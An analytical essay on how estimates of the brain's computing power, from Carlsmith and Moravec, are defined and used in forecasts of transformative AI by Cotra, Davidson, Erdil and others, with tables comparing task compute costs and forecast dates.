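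Carlsmith looks for a number of FLOP/s that is enough for any task the human brain can do. He defines a task as a required relationship between inputs and outputs, and his examples all have deadlines. One is reading new problems from the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and writing perfect answers within six hours. A computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could perform up to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP in that time. The deadline matters because a far slower computer with enough memory could eventually do the same work.

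The definition concerns only performance, so it ignores whether the computer is conscious. If a task needs a body, F covers only the brain's part. F also describes a typical brain, not a "superbrain" that combines Einstein's physics with everyone else's best skills. If M(T) is the running cost of the best possible program for task T, the definition requires

F ≥ M(T) for every task T

Carlsmith denies that any one value of F is "equivalent" to the brain. He compares the question to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, which has no answer until someone explains what they want to know. One person might want the least computation that can do the brain's tasks by any method. Another might want a program that works the way the brain does, and would have to decide how closely to copy it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) notes that a 2008 roadmap for simulating the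 brain gave estimates from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. A forecaster might instead want to know how much computation will be needed to run the first system engineers build that can do the brain's tasks.

Counting the brain's operations directly doesn't help, because the total depends on what counts as an operation. For example, ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane, open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses.

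Carlsmith proposes a useful test for any definition of brain compute. Applied to an ordinary chip, the definition should give the chip's real speed. A definition that counts only the computation required by the current task fails, because it would give far too low a figure for a 10^14 FLOP/s chip playing tic-tac-toe. He suggests asking instead about the most demanding useful task that anyone could program the machine to do. For a brain, the answer depends on what counts as programming. Teaching surely does, but Moravec's imaginary rewiring of the brain into arithmetic circuits probably goes too far, since it turns the brain into a different device.

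Even some computers can't be described by a single compute figure. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) rates Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, but its general-purpose part at only 1,000 MIPS.

Recent papers often use a single brain-compute figure as a unit of measurement. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and explains that this much computing would not necessarily reproduce a human mind. This use seems reasonable, because we can compare two amounts of hardware in a common unit without predicting what either could do.

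### The largest running cost

The smallest F that meets Carlsmith's definition is the compute needed to run the most demanding task. Among tasks at which programs already match people, naming objects seen from odd angles has one of the highest measured compute requirements, about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Everyday driving may need more, but only an upper bound is known. No program yet matches people at housework, so nobody knows the maximum.

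A brain-compute figure based on the most demanding task doesn't show how little compute other tasks need. Even if housework needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a pocket calculator is enough for multiplication. One inefficient program can also make the figure for the whole brain too high.

The researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to do at least some tasks about as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. If so, the maximum is close to the brain's full capacity, and better programs for other tasks cannot lower it. Carlsmith didn't investigate the claim. On Moravec's account, the best candidates would be tasks that combine seeing and moving, but an evolutionarily old task doesn't necessarily use most of the brain.

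### An average over tasks

An average can weight tasks by importance, for example by the hours people spend on them or the wages paid for them. Choosing the weights requires a judgement about which tasks matter more, but the resulting figure can look like a fact about the brain.

The kind of average matters even more. Take multiplication at 0.07 operations per second, written conversation at 2 × 10^11 and naming objects from odd angles at 2 × 10^13, with equal weights. The ordinary average is

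(0.07 + 2 × 10^11 + 2 × 10^13) / 3 ≈ 7 × 10^12

The geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers' product, is about 7 × 10^7, or 100,000 times lower. A tenfold saving on multiplication lowers it as much as a tenfold saving on vision, although the multiplication saving is less than one operation per second.

The ordinary average depends almost entirely on the task that needs the most computing power. If a job is 98 percent multiplication and 1 percent each of the other two tasks, the average is still 2 × 10^11, nearly all of it from vision. A computer with only that much power could not do the whole job at a person's pace, because it would fall behind whenever it had to recognise something.

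### A sum over regions

The third method multiplies each region's share of the brain's tissue by the computation a unit of that tissue is worth, then adds the results. It can correct Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second, which assumes that all brain tissue is worth as much computation per unit as the retina. Moravec called that assumption a "risky extrapolation".

Suppose that 40 percent of the brain matches the retina and the other 60 percent does only a tenth as much per unit. The 40 percent is roughly the share of perception and movement by mass, if they take up 47 percent of the cortex and a quarter of the cerebellum. The total is then

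0.4 × 10^14 + 0.6 × 10^13 = 4.6 × 10^13

The estimate falls by only about half. Even if the 60 percent did nothing, the estimate would be 4 × 10^13. Less productive tissue can lower the estimate by no more than its own share, but there is no limit to how much unusually productive tissue could raise it. If the 60 percent did ten times as much as the retina, the estimate would be 6.4 × 10^14.

Estimates from other parts of the brain suggest that a tenfold difference may be too small. Carlsmith lists several, which he did not check. Eric Drexler's estimate, based on speech recognition, implies 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and Ray Kurzweil's, based on locating sounds, implies 10^14 calculations per second. Kurzweil also cites a simulation of part of the cerebellum that used about 10^4 calculations per second for each neuron. At that rate, the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons would need 7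 × 10^14 calculations per second, 70 times what Moravec's method gives for a region with a tenth of the brain's mass. That is probably too high for most of the cerebellum's work, but it shows that the choice of sample region can matter far more than a discount for association cortex.

Carlsmith's preferred range also adds up computation across brain tissue. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) explains that the range allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each of the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes that reach synapses every second. The calculation treats synapses the same way whether they are used for seeing or for algebra.

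The definition refers to the compute needed for the most demanding task, while the estimate adds up compute across the brain's tissue. The two agree if some task uses most of the brain and no program can do it with less compute, as Christiano expects. Otherwise the total can still be enough, but it may be far more than any task needs.

The range is also uncertain, though it is often used as a yardstick. Carlsmith gives a 60 percent chance that a model with a separate unit for every neuron and synapse would need between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, a 15 percent chance that it would need less, and a 25 percent chance that it would need more.

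### Relative efficiency by task

Differences in productivity between brain tissues are small compared with differences in the brain's relative efficiency between tasks. The brain's efficiency relative to machines is about 3 × 10^14 times higher at naming objects from odd angles than at multiplying two-digit numbers. If reasoning used tissue a tenth as productive, that would account for a factor of ten. Most of the remaining gap must come from how poorly the brain's circuits suit multiplication.

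Moravec's 1998 figures implied that the brain's efficiency relative to machines varies widely by task, from 1 for vision (by construction) and 1/30 for chess to below 10^-14 for calculation. He put human calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS.

*The Universal Robot* had implied a much lower relative efficiency for chess in 1991. It rated average computers as about equal to people at chess and proving theorems, a million times better at arithmetic, and a million times worse at perception. If the brain's relative efficiency is 1 for perception, it is 10^-6 for chess and proofs and 10^-12 for arithmetic. Stockfish, the modern chess program, gives about 7 × 10^-7 for chess with B at 10^14, so the 1991 comparison now looks better than the one based on Deep Blue. This is partly luck, since the 1991 comparison was not with a world champion.

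Moravec also describes EQP, a program that in 1996 proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, executing about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions. If B is 10^15, a brain does that much in 0.15 seconds. If the proof would have taken a mathematician six months of full-time work, a computer running EQP would need about 4 × 10^7 instructions per second to match that pace.

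The first three rows of the table use Moravec's 1998 figures. In the later rows, the relative efficiencies are upper limits.

| Task | Old or recent skill | B | Running cost (operations per second) | Relative efficiency | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Old | 10^14 | 10^9 for the retina | 1 | True by construction |
| World-champion chess | Recent | 10^14 | 3 × 10^12 | 1/30 | Deep Blue used far more computation than necessary |
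| Calculation | Recent | 10^14 | Below 1 | Below 10^-14 | People vary in speed |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | Recent | 10^15 | 0.07 | 7 × 10^-17 | Up to 20 times higher if only part of the brain counts |
| The 1996 algebra proof | Recent | 10^15 | 4 × 10^7 | 4 × 10^-8 | The six months is a guess |
| World-champion chess | Recent | 10^15 | 7 × 10^7 | 7 × 10^-8 | The test allowed more memory than old computers had |
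| Balancing and walking | Old | 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^8 | 1.5 × 10^-7 | Simple body and no vision; human movement could need 100,000 times more |
| Transcribing speech | Mixed | 10^15 | 10^9 | 10^-6 | Understanding speech takes more |
| Naming objects in ordinary photographs | Old | 10^15 | 10^10 | 10^-5 | 1,000 categories; people may know 30,000 |
| Locating sounds | Old | 10^15 | 10^11 | 10^-4 | A rough estimate from one program |
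| Written conversation | Mixed | 10^15 | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^-4 | Whether the model really matches people |
| Racing a drone | Mixed | 10^15 | Up to 10^12 | 0.001 | One course; chip capacity, not measured use |
| Open research problems in mathematics | Recent | 10^15 | 10^12 to 2 × 10^13 | 0.001–0.02 | Model size and human working time are guesses |
| Naming objects from odd angles | Old | 10^15 | 2 × 10^13 | 0.02 | Smaller models may soon do as well |
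| Everyday driving | Recent, but relies on vision | 10^15 | Up to 10^14–10^15 | 0.1–1 | Computer capacity, not measured use |
| Handling household objects | Old | 10^15 | Unknown | Undefined | No program matches people |

Choosing a different B from Carlsmith's range could raise or lower all the later values by the same factor, up to 100, but only better programs could change their order.

Multiplication will continue to need far less computation than vision. At ten images per second, a program that used the signal from each of the optic nerve's million fibres just once per image would need at least 10^7 operations per second, over 100 million times what multiplication needs. The gap between chess and vision is less certain to last. If programmers reduced the computation needed to recognise objects from odd angles as much as they reduced it for chess after Deep Blue, it would fall to about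 5 × 10^8 operations per second, only six or seven times what chess needs.

The old-versus-recent order therefore holds only in part. Arithmetic and chess are near the bottom, as Moravec's account predicts, and robust object recognition is near the top. But balancing and walking are only just above chess, and research mathematics overlaps with vision. Walking could move up a long way once a program controls something as complicated as a human body. Mathematics could move down, since the 1996 proof shows that a simple search can solve some research problems with very little compute.

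### Moravec's landscape

In 1998, Moravec drew an early picture of how machines compare with humans across tasks, which he called a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are mountain peaks. Growing computer power is a flood that covers the lowest land first. Moravec wrote that the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half century.

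If height on the map stands for running cost, the table changes the height of some tasks. Walking looks more like a foothill, at least for a robot with a simple body. Theorem proving ranges from low ground, where the 1996 proof lies, to heights that overlap with object recognition. Hand-eye coordination is still above the water. Written conversation is somewhere in the middle, though social interaction also involves reading faces and tone of voice.

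The picture also assumes that the computing power a task requires is fixed, but chess came to require less after Deep Blue as programmers found more efficient methods. Even when computers are fast enough for a task, they can't do it until someone works out how to program it.

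## Which tasks should set the figure in forecasts of transformative AI

Moravec turned his estimate of the brain's computing power into a date by asking when researchers could afford a computer that powerful. In 1974, he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second. The price of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade, and he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million single-chip computers within about ten years, for a few billion dollars. No such project followed. By the mid-1980s he had raised the figure to 10^13 and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again, to 10^14, but because prices had begun to fall faster, he expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030.

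If anything, the hardware arrived earlier than the forecast from the 1980s predicted. A $10,000 graphics chip in 2020 was already about ten times as fast as the forecast required, but nobody had a program that could do everything a person can.

In the 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec sketched a simple version of his reasoning. It assumes that human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, that each researcher starts with 100 MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. The required millionfold increase takes about 20 halvings, so human-level AI arrives in year 20. If the brain figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only 3.3 years. Firing seven-eighths of the researchers and giving the rest eight times the computing power brings the date forward by three years, provided that those who remain can make all the necessary discoveries in time. Hanson replied that the model also needed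 to include the number of trials the discoveries would take. Another weakness is that the model uses one threshold for every task.

### Cotra's route through training

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took this to mean AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast, or roughly 30 percent a year instead of 3.

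By 2020, running a brain-sized program was no longer the main obstacle. Open Philanthropy notes that the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 400 times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. So Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone could afford to train such a program. The main calculation has five steps:

1. The brain does about 10^15 FLOP/s.
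2. A transformative model built with the methods of 2020 would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP/s.
3. In existing networks, computation rises in proportion to the number of parameters. A network that uses 10^16 FLOP/s would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, a little below Cotra's figure for the brain's synapses.
4. Larger networks need more training examples. The number rises roughly as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, and Cotra's results imply about 10^14 examples.
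5. In each example, the model runs for a certain time, H, before training can tell how well it did. Cotra calls this the horizon.

The training computation is then

10^16 FLOP/s × H seconds × 10^14 examples = 10^30 × H FLOP

H is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but it could be months or years for learning a complicated new skill. Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore used three ranges of H, along with three other biological comparisons, and gave each a weight.

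| Basis of the estimate | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, H from 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| One human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
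| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

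The choice of tasks affects step 2. Devices that people design tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, which suggests that a program would need more computation than a brain. But natural selection gave the brain skills for surviving in the wild that an office assistant doesn't need, so Cotra lowered her estimate about tenfold. After both adjustments and some rough comparisons between AI systems and animals such as bees, she estimated that a program would need ten times as much computation as a brain.

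A tenfold discount for unneeded skills now looks too small for some kinds of work. A machine that proves new theorems at a mathematician's pace seems to need between 10^12 and 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is 500 to 10,000 times less than 10^16. Those estimates depend on a guess about the model's size, but that guess would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred to close the gap.

### How far the figure moves the date

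Suppose, then, that 10^16 is a thousand times too high for the tasks that matter. If the computation available for training grows fourfold a year, and the amount required falls by the same factor of a thousand, the date comes forward by

log(1,000) / log(4) ≈ 5 years

In Cotra's model the effect is larger, because a smaller network also needs fewer examples. The training computation falls by a factor of 1,000 × 1,000^0.8, or about 250,000, and the forecast date moves nine years earlier.

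The growth rate matters at least as much. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits Cotra's forecast using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox compared forecasters' assumptions with data from Epoch AI on the growth of "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Forecasters had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the data put the growth at 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200 percent a year instead of the assumed 30 percent. Cotra had acknowledged that she had researched this part of the model least, and she had relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers.

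| Yearly growth in effective computation | Years gained if training needs 1,000 times less | Years gained if it needs 250,000 times less | Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 5.4 | 9.7 | 22 |
| 4-fold | 5.0 | 9.0 | 20 |
| 10.7-fold | 2.9 | 5.2 | 12 |

The last column uses Astral Codex Ten's rough estimate that the forecast had to cover twelve orders of magnitude. Over that range, correcting the growth rate shortens the forecast by ten years, about as much as cutting the brain figure a thousandfold would at the old rate. Faster growth also makes the brain figure less important, because the same error shifts the forecast by fewer years.

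These growth rates allow a rough check on the table of estimates. If the largest training runs of late 2026 use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, as Epoch AI's trend suggests, and algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the runs are equivalent to about 4 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms, or about a third of Cotra's median for the shortest horizons. The economy has not begun to grow ten times as fast, but the result is fairly close for a model whose inputs could each have been wrong by a factor of a hundred.

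Astral Codex Ten considers the shortest horizons ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative. This seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task would take a human expert, whereas Cotra's H is how long a model has to run before it can be scored in training. Cotra expected some behaviour learned over short horizons to carry over to longer tasks, much as a model trained on increasingly long sums may learn to add numbers of any length.

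### Letting tasks differ

Tom Davidson's 2023 model keeps Cotra's approach but drops the single threshold. AI automates cognitive tasks gradually, and the model includes a gap between the training computation needed to automate 20 percent of them and the amount needed for all. As AI automates parts of research, research speeds up, which shortens the time until the remaining tasks are automated. This feedback brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the model, the date became 2030.

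The size of the gap determines how long the world spends with AI that can do some jobs and not others. If the gap were a factor of 10,000, effective computation would take about seven years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, and about four years at 10.7-fold. A gap of that size is plausible, because naming objects seen from odd angles takes a machine about 100 times as much computation to run as written conversation does, and an economy contains harder tasks than either. However, a task that takes more computation to run doesn't always take more to train.

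Davidson's approach fits the evidence on relative efficiency better than Cotra's, because that evidence shows large differences between tasks. It also requires forecasters to decide which tasks AI must be able to do to transform the world, rather than how much computing power the brain is equivalent to.

### The candidates

Carlsmith's standard covers every task the brain can do, so a forecaster doesn't have to guess which abilities matter. But many of these tasks, such as catching a ball or recognising an old classmate, have little to do with economic growth. If one of them turned out to need the most computation, it would determine the forecast date for transformative AI, even if the tasks that matter for growth needed less. The standard is therefore more useful as an upper limit on the computing power transformative AI could need than as a forecast of when it will arrive.

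In 2020, Cotra was considering almost all the work that people can do remotely by computer, which includes much of science, engineering and management and needs no robots. Cotra thought that a model would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as people do. Animals have been learning for hundreds of millions of generations, so training a model to learn well might require horizons as long as an animal's generation, which is months or years. This is Moravec's argument applied to learning instead of vision, and it accounts for much of the weight Cotra gave to long horizons.

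Training even a small model could be expensive. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a model to pick up unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model smaller than a mouse's brain, running at 10^11 FLOP/s with 3 × 10^9 parameters. Her estimate was 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took to train three years later. That much compute would have cost about $200 million at 2020 prices.

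In 2022, Cotra changed her forecast to require only that AI could do AI research. If AI could do most of the work of building better AI, she argued, that better AI would soon automate the rest of science. For example, if people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made progress ten times as fast would need one. AI research also suits short horizons, since programmers can test many small changes quickly and have huge amounts of code to train on. A model that does it well might never need to learn unfamiliar skills as fast as people do. Cotra's median moved from 2050 to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030. She listed the change of tasks first among her reasons, ahead of any new result in AI.

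Other forecasts use different tasks. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, requires AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Read strictly, this includes handling samples and repairing equipment, so it is a much harder standard than automating AI research. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers only one job, software engineering. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

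Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how much the choice of task matters. In January, she gave a 10 percent chance in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. She gave 5 percent for AI that outperforms top human experts and 2.5 percent for AI that could sustain itself without people, which would presumably have to do physical work too. A month later, in the same newsletter's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

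AI research has a practical advantage as a milestone because people can measure progress towards it without a brain-compute figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast at first and 4 times as fast seven months later. The update treats a 20-fold speed-up as full automation. To reach that, the speed-up minus 1 would have to grow from 3 to 19, which would take a little over a year at the update's estimate of five months per doubling. The staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but the trend is still informative if their bias stays the same.

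Erdil argues that brain comparisons are most useful for tasks that AI can't do at all, since there may be no other evidence to go on. If so, the figure matters least for AI research, where developers can watch success rates rise, and most for tasks such as handling household objects. But M(T), the computation needed to run a program that matches people, is still unknown for those tasks.

### Physical work and experiments

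The remaining candidate is the hardest task that holds up the rest. Even if AI makes most work much faster, the work it can't speed up will limit the total. If s is the share of working time that AI can't speed up, and AI makes everything else k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

If physical work that AI doesn't speed up makes up 20 percent of the economy, the overall speed-up can never exceed five, however much AI speeds up everything else. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires growth ten times as fast, which is possible only if that share is 10 percent or less. Physical work probably makes up more of the economy than that. On this argument, a forecast of transformative AI should use the computation a robot needs to do a plumber's job, even if AI can do mathematics with far less.

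The same formula applies inside an AI laboratory. If researchers spend half their time on coding and AI makes coding 20 times as fast, research becomes only 1.9 times as fast, because the experiments still take as long. Some of Cotra's readers made this objection in 2022, pointing out that large experiments need scarce computing power and that removing the human researchers would not make the computers any faster.

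The evidence from 2026 supports the objection in part. With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This doubling is large but smaller than the fourfold speed-up in coding that Anthropic's staff had reported earlier in the year, as one would expect if coding is only part of the work.

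The main reply is that s is not fixed. A laboratory with cheap, fast researchers can analyse each experiment more thoroughly, test ideas on small models first and skip experiments that are unlikely to work. Outside the laboratory, AI can guide an unskilled person through a repair, and people who lose office jobs can take up physical work. AI researchers can also work on robotics directly, and general-purpose language models already lead some robot rankings. If software progress carries over to robots, physical work delays the rest only until those robots are developed and built.

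That reply seems stronger for AI research than for the economy as a whole. Researchers can redesign an experiment, but a trial measuring five-year survival takes five years, and factories take time to build. Cotra's standard of tenfold growth therefore probably depends on physical work, while a forecast of when AI will transform AI research does not. Basing that forecast on the brain's most demanding abilities would make the predicted date too late.

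### Erdil's list after two years

The evolutionary argument also makes predictions about the order in which AI will take over jobs. In December 2024, Erdil used it to draw up a list. He expected AI to automate skills early if they are new in evolutionary terms, vary widely between people and come with plenty of training data. He named four kinds of work:

- the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research
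- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital images
- large parts of senior management, though he expected people to keep the jobs themselves for social and legal reasons

He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later, because their work demands dexterity. He did not consider teachers and pharmacists protected, even though they also work in person, because their jobs require little complex perception or movement.

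Two years later, the first two predictions look very accurate. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026, and more than 200 of the results that OpenAI released in October were full solutions to open problems. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI completing very large software engineering tasks when the results are easy to check. Robots still struggle with dishwashers, so mechanics' and plumbers' jobs seem safe from automation for now. The predictions about art and management are harder to score because people disagree about what counts as a good novel or a well-run company.

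However, the list is a weak test of the evolutionary argument. AI was already much better at code than at plumbing in 2024, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have written a similar list. Erdil also took into account the supply of training data, which favours software regardless of how recently the skills it requires evolved. Driving goes against the rule, since it relies heavily on perception and Waymo's cars already drive themselves.

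Another explanation, that AI does best at tasks where a program can check the result, predicts many of the same successes. The two explanations differ on art and management, which are recent skills but not easy to check. If AI takes over management as quickly as it took over software, that would favour Erdil's explanation.

OpenAI's figures also show a difference that evolutionary age can't explain. Its agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, and neither kind of task existed fifty years ago. Horizon length has a similar limitation. In 2020, Cotra listed work that short-horizon training could probably automate, including customer service, research assistance and coding, but also repetitive factory work such as tying knots and folding. Progress has been much faster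 on the office tasks than on the manual ones, which Moravec's distinction helps explain and horizon length does not.

### 2030 or 2040

Patel said he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation.

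Part of the ten-year difference arises because matching the best experts in every field mostly takes reasoning and knowledge, whereas full automation also includes manual work such as plumbing. Erdil's 2024 list puts research early and dexterous work late, which is consistent with both dates. But the two also disagree about research itself. Erdil gave only about a 20 percent chance that AI will improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

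The brain-compute figure can't explain much of the difference. If effective computation keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, training computation will grow by a factor of 2 × 10^10 in ten years. To account for that, the two men would have to disagree about the figure by a factor of about 500,000, even in Cotra's model, where the figure affects both the size of the network and the number of examples. Carlsmith's whole range spans a factor of only 10,000. Most of their disagreement must therefore be about other things, such as whether that growth can last and how long physical work and experiments will delay the rest.
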